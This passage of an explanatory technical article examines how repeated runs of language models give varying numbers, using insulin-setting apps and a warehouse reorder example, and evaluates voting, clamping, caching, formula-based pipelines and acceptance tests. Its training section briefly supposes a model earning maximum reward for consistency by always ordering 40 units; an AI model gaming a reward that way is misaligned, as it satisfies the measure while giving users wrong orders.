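The first term measures how much a model's number changes with the picture, and the other two measure how much it changes from run to run. The two models varied by similar amounts from run to run, but GPT-5.1 varied more overall because it was more sensitive to the picture. A person who photographs lunch once and asks once gets a number subject to both kinds of variation.

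None of these models is small, and in most apps a person still sees the number before taking insulin. There is little evidence about small models in this setting. Lops, Ramdan and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to give recommendations within an insulin loop (*Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*), but only in a simulator and alongside a second controller.

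### Errors that outlast one meal

A wrong carbohydrate count affects one dose. Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop* points out that the insulin system's maximum dose limits the damage and its later adjustments correct part of the error. A wrong setting affects every automatic correction from then on, including those made while the person is asleep.

In August 2026, Street tested TuneMyBG, a paid app that gave users a file of their diabetes data and four prompts to paste into any chatbot. The chatbot's final answer recommended changes to their insulin settings. For Diabettech's *The world’s first digital endo*, Street ran this procedure up to 50 times on each of 11 models, always with the same 14-day record. Only the first prompt met the strict definition of an identical input, because each later one followed the model's own earlier replies.

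Gemini 3.6 Flash lowered the limit on active insulin in 49 of 50 conversations, but the new limit ranged from 4 to 15 units. Across the conversations, it recommended 18 different combinations of that limit and a second safety limit. In about four out of five conversations, its main recommendation was to raise the overnight glucose targets, and in the rest it was to cut the background insulin at midnight. At those rates, two users with identical records would get different main recommendations 32% of the time.

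DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the sensitivity factor, which is how far one unit of insulin is expected to lower blood glucose, in 20 of 48 conversations. Its suggestions ranged from 30 to 180, while the current setting was 56. To lower glucose by 100 points, the system would give 3.3 units at a setting of 30, 1.8 at 56 and 0.6 at 180. A wrong setting would make every correction dose wrong until someone changed it back.

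Four other models did not change the safety limits in any conversation, so the problem depended heavily on the choice of model. The developer withdrew the app after Street published the results.

### What a reviewer can see in one number

Having a person approve each order helps with some of these errors. A stock manager would probably question an order for 400 units of a part that sells 40 a week, and a diner would question 484 grams of carbohydrate on one plate. A commenter on Street's first post argued that nobody should enter 480 grams if they have never eaten that much.

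Plausible numbers are harder to catch. Suppose a manager rejects every order for 100 units and reruns the software until it returns something else. The remaining answers are 40, with probability 0.575, and 50, with probability 0.425. This removes the most expensive orders, but two approved orders would still differ on the contract 49% of the time, compared with 50% before.

A single number also doesn't show whether it is typical. Someone who sees 50 cannot tell whether the model would return 50 in every run or in two runs out of five. They would also have no reason to suspect an estimate of 28 grams for a sandwich unless they checked the packet.

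Written explanations do not necessarily help. In the test of TuneMyBG, both versions of Gemini's main advice cited the same correct figure, that 18.5% of glucose readings around 1 a.m. were low. A reviewer who confirmed that figure might then have approved either recommendation. The app's own check was weaker still. It verified only that all 23 settings were present and correctly copied, so it would accept a sensitivity factor of 180 as readily as one of 56.

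The *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models* (Street, January 2026), written for a British diabetes technology network, advises people to review and "sense check" any change to insulin settings that an AI suggests. This is sound advice for catching extreme values, but a reviewer has to see more than one run to know how much the number varies.

Researchers can overlook the spread for the same reason. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* analysed only one output when a model produced several for the same meal description. This can give a reasonable estimate of average accuracy over many meals, but it can't show what answer a user would have got by asking again.

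### Audit and equal treatment

An auditor who asks why the warehouse signed a contract in March can read the saved prompt and answer. Running the prompt again may produce a different answer, so the auditor can confirm what the software did but not that the prompt led to it. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* argues that any flip rate above zero makes audit trails unreliable, because two students with identical records can get different recommendations. That claim is too strong if the system logs every answer, since the log still shows what each student was told, although nothing in it justifies the difference between their recommendations.

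Whether a developer can log the model's answers depends on how the product works. Street notes that the developer never sees the answers when users paste prompts into a chatbot themselves or connect an app to a model through their own account. A developer who runs the service can record the answers, compare them across users and notice when a new model version changes the advice.

Run-to-run variation can also lead to unequal treatment. If two applicants have identical CVs and only one makes the shortlist, neither the employer nor the rejected applicant can give a reason for the difference. The process may still be statistically neutral, since each applicant had the same chance. An announced lottery would also give them equal chances, but people who submit a CV expect its contents to decide the result.

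Random variation also makes real discrimination harder to detect. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study that gave seven chatbots the same financial scenarios and changed only the person's race and gender. Three recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. The prompts differed, so this is not run-to-run variation, but if each version were run only once, the answers could differ by chance alone.

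Distinguishing bias from noise takes many runs. Suppose a model approves an application 45% of the time when the applicant belongs to one group and 55% of the time when the same application comes from another. An auditor would need about 390 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With one run of each, the two versions would get different decisions about half the time whether or not the model discriminated. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* likewise concludes that only repeated evaluations can distinguish bias from noise in hiring.

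### When the spread does little harm

Many decisions tolerate a varying number. A standard formula for stock ordering, which assumes steady demand and counts only the costs of storing goods and placing orders, gives the cost of ordering Q units instead of the best quantity Q*:

cost relative to the minimum = ½ × (Q/Q* + Q*/Q)

If the best order is 40, ordering 50 raises the cost by 2.5% and ordering 100 raises it by 45%. With the probabilities from the reorder example, the average increase is about 3.3%, and two thirds of it comes from the rare order of 100. A warehouse with no contract threshold could ignore the variation between 40 and 50.

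The spread also matters less when other uncertainty is larger. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 40 units and the model's orders add independent variation with a standard deviation of 13, the combined standard deviation is sqrt(40² + 13²), or about 42. Removing the model's variation would lower the standard deviation of the warehouse's stock by only about 5%.

A decision that flips between runs can also be harmless if the two actions are almost equally good. Jev's verdicts changed only in borderline cases, where a careful person might have decided either way. This argument works better for a firm than for an applicant, because a firm loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good candidates, while the candidate it rejects misses out on the job.

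The alternative to a varying model may be worse. In the Beer Game, the best setup used the small model Qwen-3 4B with shared data, tuned prompts and spending limits. Averaged over 30 games, it cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that language models' orders in a supply chain game varied much less than people's. It measured the variance of orders, which also depends on changes in stock and demand, so it doesn't isolate run-to-run variation. But both results suggest a firm should compare a varying model with whatever would replace it.

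### Comparing the costs

The spread is worth removing if it costs more than removing it would. Its expected cost is the average cost over all the answers the model might give, minus the cost of the answer a steadier system would give. It is easy to forget to subtract that second cost, but a steadier system can give the same wrong answer every time.

Greedy decoding is the simplest way to remove the spread in the reorder example, and it would always order 40 units. Suppose the earlier costs apply, each unit short loses £3 in sales, and missing a contract that the warehouse needs costs £50. The contract is worth having only when the right order is 50.

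| Right order | Cost of ordering 40 | Cost of ordering 50 | Cost of ordering 100 | Average cost with sampling | Cost with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | £0 | £60 | £310 | £39.74 | £0 |
| 50 units | £80 | £0 | £250 | £56.18 | £80 |

Removing the spread with greedy decoding saves £39.74 a night if 40 is the right order and costs an extra £23.82 if 50 is. Greedy decoding is cheaper as long as 50 is right on fewer than about 63% of nights. The technician can estimate that share only from past records.

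If each order is right half the time, greedy decoding saves about £8 a night for this part. A fix that costs more than £8 a night in slower processing or extra hardware is not worth buying for this part alone. Measuring the spread is usually affordable. Street's 490 conversations cost about £150, which the warehouse would recover in 19 nights.

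## Ways to reduce the spread or limit its effects

### Greedy decoding and stored answers

Greedy decoding is easy to turn on, though a busy server may also need batch-invariant kernels to return the same output for the same input. In the reorder example, greedy decoding makes the model recommend 40 units every time, even if the right quantity is 50.

Storing answers gives the same repeatability without changing the model. When the software first receives a prompt, it runs the model and saves the answer with the prompt, the model version and the settings. If an identical request arrives later, it returns the saved answer. This also works with hosted models that do not allow greedy decoding.

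But the saved answer is a random draw. In the reorder example, it has a 45% chance of triggering the bulk contract, and every later request would repeat that outcome. If 1,000 parts had this distribution, about 50 would have a saved order for 100 units. Saving the greedy answer, or one that a person has checked, avoids this.

Storing answers helps only when requests repeat, and the stock summary changes most nights, so the software would rarely find a match. The main benefit is that neither a retry nor a rerun prompted by a supplier can produce a new number on the same night. The software should therefore file each answer under the part number and date instead of the exact text of the request, so that changing a few words doesn't produce a new number either. If the stock figures turn out to be wrong, someone then has to delete the stored answer.

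### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing anything outside a required format. Before sampling each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. The warehouse could allow only digits, up to three per reply, so that every reply contained a usable number.

Without such a restriction, models can regularly return unusable replies. In *Introducing HALC*, Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025) sent more than two million requests to local Mistral models that labelled reader comments. They also had to send many extra requests during development, often because the models returned invalid JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs.

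A format rule does not affect the choice between 40, 50 and 100, which are all valid orders. Allowing only a few values can widen the gap between runs. If the supplier sells in boxes of 50 and the software rounds to the nearest box, a recommendation of 74 becomes 50 and one of 76 becomes 100.

Blocking values has a different effect from rounding them. If the software lets the model write only 50 or 100, rescaling divides the probability of 40 between them in proportion to their original probabilities, so 50 rises to 89% and 100 rises from 5% to 11%. Letting the model write 40 and then rounding it to 50 would leave 100 at 5%.

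An example in the prompt can make answers consistent because models imitate it, whether or not it suits the problem. In *Numbers Beat Words*, Shu, Chen and Li (2026) had open models on local hardware propose settings for a controller that regulates water levels in a set of connected tanks. In all ten runs, the proposals had the same unusual structure, with one control loop dominating the other. A later test showed that the prompt's sample answer, meant only to illustrate the format, leaned toward the same structure. With a neutral sample, the proposals still beat simple methods but no longer reliably had that structure. Similarly, a warehouse prompt that uses an order of 50 to illustrate its format might lead the model to recommend 50 more often.

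### Combining several runs

The warehouse could run the model five times and order the median. The median is 100 only if at least three of the five answers are 100:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012

Using the median of five answers reduces the chance of ordering 100 from 5% to about 0.1%. The mean would give less protection. For example, answers of 40, 40, 40, 50 and 100 have a median of 40 but a mean of 54, which would trigger the contract.

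The median does much less for the contract decision. Each run recommends at least 50 units with probability 0.454, and the median does so if three or more runs do:

10 × 0.454³ × 0.546² + 5 × 0.454⁴ × 0.546 + 0.454⁵ = 0.414

Two such decisions disagree 49% of the time (2 × 0.414 × 0.586), compared with 50% for single runs. Adding more runs would reduce disagreement only slowly.

| Runs combined | Chance of ordering 100 | Chance of the contract | Chance that two decisions differ | Standard deviation of orders |
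|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% | 50% | 13.0 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 41% | 49% | 5.3 |
| 25 | almost 0 | 32% | 44% | 4.7 |
| 101 | almost 0 | 18% | 29% | 3.8 |

A rare answer can determine the result only if several runs produce it, which is very unlikely. Near a threshold, about half the runs fall on each side, so the majority among five is almost as random as a single run. Cutting the disagreement to 5% there would take about 450 runs per order. The median works better further from the threshold. For a part that triggers the contract in 20% of runs, using five runs reduces the disagreement from 32% to 11%.

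With the costs used earlier, taking the median of five runs lowers the average cost from £39.74 to £25.14 a night if the right order is 40, and from £56.18 to £47.15 if it is 50. All of the saving comes from avoiding orders of 100. At 3.84 seconds per run, five runs for each of 1,000 parts would take 5.3 hours, compared with 64 minutes for one run each.

Combining runs cannot remove bias, because it moves the result towards the answer the model already tends to give. With 101 runs combined, the warehouse orders 40 units 82% of the time, which is worse than using a single run if the right order is 50.

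On hard questions, a small model's most frequent answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared single answers with a vote among 64 on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions. Voting could likewise improve the warehouse's orders on average while making them worse for most parts.

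Even with five votes, voting can give a wrong answer where greedy decoding gives a right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on mathematics problems. Depending on the model and the problem set, voting corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had only one or two of the five votes. Keeping the greedy answer when no option gets three votes might avoid some of this harm, but would also lose some of the corrections.

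The way a firm installs its model may also affect the spread. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, answers varied more when the model's parameters were compressed to 4 bits, a common way to fit a model on a cheap machine. The average number of different answers among five samples rose from 3.8 to 4.2 for Qwen and from 3.0 to 3.5 for Gemma. The researchers made only one set of samples for each setup, so they treat this as an association.

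There is little evidence that giving more weight to confident answers improves on a plain majority vote. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting answers by confidence across eight models and five sets of questions, and none was reliably better.

### Acting only when runs agree

The software can query the model several times and act on the number only if the answers agree. Otherwise it abstains and uses a fallback, such as a fixed formula, or asks a person.

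In the reorder example, three runs all return the same number with this probability:

0.546³ + 0.404³ + 0.050³ = 0.229

The software would therefore hold back the order 77% of the time. It can stop as soon as two answers differ, so it needs 2.5 runs on average instead of three. Almost none of the orders it places are for 100, but 71% are for 40 and 29% are for 50, so two of them would still differ on the contract 41% of the time.

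A tolerance of 10 units would hold back far fewer orders. Only an answer of 100 alongside a smaller one would count as disagreement, which would send about 14% of cases to the fallback. However, the software would accept 40 and 50 as agreeing, so the contract would still depend on chance. The rule should therefore require answers that are close in size and lead to the same decision.

The amount of work abstention creates depends on the mix of parts. If a part gets its usual order in 98% of runs, requiring three identical answers holds back about 6% of its orders. A warehouse with 900 such parts and 100 like the reorder example would have to decide about 130 orders another way every night.

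Yang and colleagues describe a way to save runs. Their software first makes one greedy run and measures the average gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens. It samples further answers only when that gap is small. If N is the number of votes and p the share of prompts that need a vote, the average number of runs is:

1 + (N − 1) × p

If 20% of prompts get five votes, the average is 1.8 runs per prompt instead of 5. In the researchers' tests, the method removed 36% to 79% of the computation and kept about 98% of the accuracy of voting on every prompt. The 98% figure is uncertain because the lower ends of its margins of error were between 76% and 86%. The warehouse could adapt the method by adding runs whenever the greedy order is close to 50 units.

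Agreement among repeated answers is only weak evidence that an order is right. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight answers and accepted the most common one if it had at least 75% of them, and otherwise took a vote among 64. This saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy. On the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. The questions were very hard for these models, so agreement may be more informative on routine stock orders.

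A person can be a useful fallback. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people played an inventory game in which they saw a hosted model's recommendation and reasoning before ordering. They scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.482 when the model ordered alone. But those players reviewed every decision, and someone with 130 orders to settle each night may give each one less thought.

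### Limits, smoothing and fallbacks

A limit reduces the effect of a bad number after the model has produced it. Clamping replaces any value above a maximum with the maximum, and any value below a minimum with the minimum. If the warehouse clamps orders at 70 units, the most its shelf can hold, an answer of 100 becomes 70. The standard deviation of the orders falls from 13 to 7.4 units without extra runs. The chance of triggering the contract stays at 45%, because an order of 70 still triggers it.

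A maximum of 49 would stop the model from triggering the contract. The firm would then have to decide on the contract separately, perhaps once a quarter based on past sales. For a threshold decision, this works better than any practical number of votes.

Smoothing moves only part of the way from the previous value to the new one:

new value = (1 − β) × previous value + β × proposal

At β = 0.5, smoothing reduces the standard deviation of independent proposals from 13 units to 7.5. It also delays the response to real changes in demand, with only half of a change reaching the order on the first night and three quarters by the second. Smoothing also spreads an outlier over time. If the previous order was 45 and the model returns 100, the smoothed order is 72.5. Even if the model returns 40 the next night, the order is 56, so one rare answer triggers the contract twice. Clamping before smoothing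 reduces this effect.

*LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026) combines these measures in a system that divides transmission power among eight radio channels. A person writes a policy in ordinary language, such as giving priority to two of the channels. GPT-OSS, which at 20 billion parameters is above the usual limit for a small model, takes the policy and the state of the channels as input. It returns a weight for each channel and can also return a new total power budget.

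Ordinary code then processes those numbers:

1. It sets negative weights to zero and rescales the weights to add up to one. If they are all zero, it makes them equal.
2. It clamps the power budget to a safe range.
3. It smooths the weights and the budget with β = 0.5.
4. If the model fails to respond or returns something unreadable, it keeps the last valid values.

A conventional optimiser uses the model's weights to choose each channel's signal strength. A channel's power is the square of its strength. If the total power exceeds the budget, the software multiplies every strength by the square root of the budget divided by the total. With a budget of 40 and a total of 50, the multiplier is sqrt(40/50), or 0.894, and the new total is 40. The system therefore stays within its power budget whatever weights the model returns.

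That guarantee doesn't ensure that the weights are good or consistent. In one test, Wadayama told the system to equalise the channels, then abruptly made the strong channels weak and the weak ones strong. At the end, the gap between the best and worst channels was 0.22 bits, 60% smaller than the 0.55 bits with fixed equal weights. This gap measures differences between channels, not between repeated runs. The fixed weights were also meant to maximise the total rather than equalise the channels, so the comparison mainly shows that the model followed the policy.

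A safety layer must do more when the model sets the controls directly. Rayar's fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter fluid-process controller, which had a 39.2% rate of invented content, planned three steps ahead and weighted level errors twice as heavily as temperature errors. It was right about the level every time. An earlier version, which Rayar describes in *Experiment A*, had no invented content or format errors, but its overall accuracy was only 60.0%. The effect of planning ahead is unclear because the two accuracy figures measure different things and the versions also had different training records and prompts.

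If a safety layer rejected every output with invented content, the fallback would run the process about two fifths of the time. If rejections were independent, three consecutive outputs would all be rejected about 6% of the time. Holding the last valid setting for that long might be unsafe, so a fallback that does this needs as much testing as the model.

Rule-based checks can catch a large share of bad proposals when engineers know what to look for. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, built a validator that compares each proposed action with the plant's piping diagram to check, for example, whether a named valve exists, whether the system can operate it and what lies downstream. Over 50 repeated runs, models proposed unsafe actions 10% to 70% of the time, and the validator caught all the unsafe actions of the types it covered. These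 checks would not catch an unnecessary order for 50 units, because such an order breaks no rule.

Software can also ask the model to correct a rejected answer. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked hosted models to write passages at a set reading level, which ordinary code measured with standard formulas. Single attempts met the target 21% to 32% of the time. When the code checked existing passages and requested small edits, 93% to 99% met it. The researchers note that this shows control over the formulas, not over how hard people find the text. Similarly, forcing an order into a permitted range does not establish whether 40 is better than 50.

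### Letting a formula or simulation set the number

The model's spread matters less if other software calculates the order. The warehouse could use a standard formula:

order = weekly sales × weeks to cover + safety stock − stock on hand

With sales of 20 units a week, three weeks to cover, a safety stock of 10 and 30 units on the shelf, the formula gives an order of 40. The model would only extract facts from text, such as a delivery time in a supplier's email. Extraction errors would still affect the order. If the model wrongly reads the email as adding half a week to the delivery time, the order rises to 50 and triggers the contract. But a delivery time is much easier to check against the email than a recommended quantity.

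*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) describes a system of this kind for small businesses. A hosted model questions the manager and fills in a table of costs, delivery times and demand. Conventional algorithms then work out when and how much to order. In tests with a simulated manager, total inventory costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o made the decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o the true figures did not significantly improve its results, so its main weakness was the calculation.

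Baek and colleagues found a less clear advantage across 1,320 inventory problems. With the hosted Gemini 3 Flash, a formula alone scored 0.445, the model alone scored 0.494, and the formula using the model's estimates scored 0.501. The best result, 0.538, came when the model was given the formula's answer and made the final decision. The model could recognise seasonal products and lost deliveries, which the formula could not. A firm that lets a formula make the final decision may therefore give up some profit for steadier orders. Gemini 3 Flash is a large model, and a small one might make worse changes to the formula's answer.

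A firm can also use the model only while designing the system. In *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes candidate ordering rules as code, and an optimiser tunes each rule's parameters before comparing the rules. The best-performing rule can then run every night without the model. Two design sessions might produce different rules, but the firm can test one thoroughly before using it.

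The model can stay in nightly use if its proposals are tested in simulation. In industrial systems, the simulator is often a digital twin, a software copy of the plant. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes manufacturing systems in which a model supervises existing controllers and a digital twin helps evaluate the model's proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz used a simulation to check each step of a recovery plan and asked the model to try again if a step failed.

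For the warehouse, simulating the orders proposed in five runs would work much better than taking their median. The software could calculate each order's expected cost from past sales and choose the cheapest. If 40 is the best order, at least one of the five runs proposes it 98% of the time (1 − 0.454⁵), so two decisions would disagree on the contract only about 4% of the time. If 50 is best, these figures are 92% and about 14%. Both cases assume that the simulation ranks the orders correctly and uses the same sales data each time.

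However, a simulation that good could test every quantity from 0 to 200, so the warehouse would hardly need the model's proposals. Shu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their water tanks. An established method for setting the controller from a single experiment requires an engineer to choose one parameter. The language model chose a usable value in eight of ten runs, while the median of a few measured response times worked in all ten. After further tuning, the established method also controlled the tanks better than the language model's proposals did, scoring 11.1 against 12.0 (lower is better).

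### Training for consistency

Training could in principle reward a model for giving the same number every time, but the reward must also depend on whether the number is right. Otherwise, a model could earn the maximum reward by always ordering 40 units.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to be consistent across reworded prompts, rather than across repeats of the same prompt. They paired questions about jobs and investments that differed only in whether the person was male or female. Their method, GRPO, generates several answers, scores each one and makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score was based on entropy, a measure of how varied the words in an answer are. It rewarded both high entropy, as a sign of useful information, and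 a small difference in entropy between answers to the male and female versions.

Before training, answers to the job questions had an average entropy of 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women. After training, both averaged 4.56. The original difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07), as could the one for investment questions (p = 0.16), so the training had little inconsistency to remove.

Like other text measures, entropy does not reflect changes in a recommended number. "Order 40 units" and "Order 400 units" have the same entropy because each contains three different words.

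Ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples is better established, but mainly for improving accuracy. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that the general-purpose Llama 3 8B produced the right control command 37% of the time. After training on pairs of events and commands, the larger models in the comparison reached 95% to 100%. Margin fine-tuning is meant more directly to improve repeatability, but it protects only against small changes in the logits. The warehouse would have to measure the spread of its orders before and after using any of these methods.

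### An acceptance test for the reorder system

Before the warehouse lets the software place orders, the technician can test the whole pipeline, including any voting, limits and fallback. The test needs saved prompts from the past year and the best order for each, which the technician can work out from the sales that followed. A reasonable set might contain 100 parts chosen at random, 60 whose recent orders were close to 50 units, and 40 unusual cases such as late deliveries, missing figures and parts that had stopped selling.

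Running each of the 200 prompts 30 times gives 6,000 results. At 3.84 seconds per run, this takes 6.4 hours with one model run per order, or 32 hours with the median of five. The technician should spread the runs over several nights and vary the number of requests in the queue, so that any effect of batching can appear. Reich and colleagues used a similar design on a larger scale, labelling 100 comments 50 times each with 100 different prompts.

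The limits below are examples, and the firm should set its own from the costs of its errors.

| What to check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Unusable replies | Fewer than 0.5% of runs, all of which reach the fallback |
| Size of orders | For 95% of parts, at least 29 of 30 orders within 5 units of that part's median |
| Bulk contract | No order of 50 or more goes out without a person's approval |
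| Maximum order | No order above 70 units in any run |
| Orders left to a person | No more than 3% of the randomly chosen parts, or about 30 a night |
| Accuracy | Lower average cost than the fixed formula on the same prompts |

The condition on order size is stricter than the nine matches in ten required for a SURE label, because the warehouse places orders every night. The accuracy condition is meant to catch bias, since a biased model that gives the same answer every time could pass every other check. The approval and maximum-order conditions depend on ordinary code, so a single failure means the code has a fault.

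A part like the one in the reorder example would fail on size with single sampled runs, because its orders of 50 and 100 are too far from the median of 40. Using the median of five runs would not fix this, because 41% of its orders would still be for 50 or more. The technician could switch to greedy decoding, if it passes the accuracy check, or use the formula for that part.

Software that passes the test can still have a fault. If a fault affects 1% of parts, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 parts in the test is affected, however many times the technician runs each one. For the first few weeks, the software could therefore recommend orders without placing them while staff compare its numbers with their own.

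The technician should repeat the full test after any change to the model file, its compression, the prompt, the decoding settings, the serving software or the graphics card. New contract terms also require a retest, because they move the threshold even if the model stays the same. Between full tests, the software can replay 20 saved prompts each week and stop automatic ordering if the results fall outside the limits. It should also raise an alarm if the share of orders reaching the fallback doubles, which may mean that the stock summaries have changed in a way the test didn't cover.
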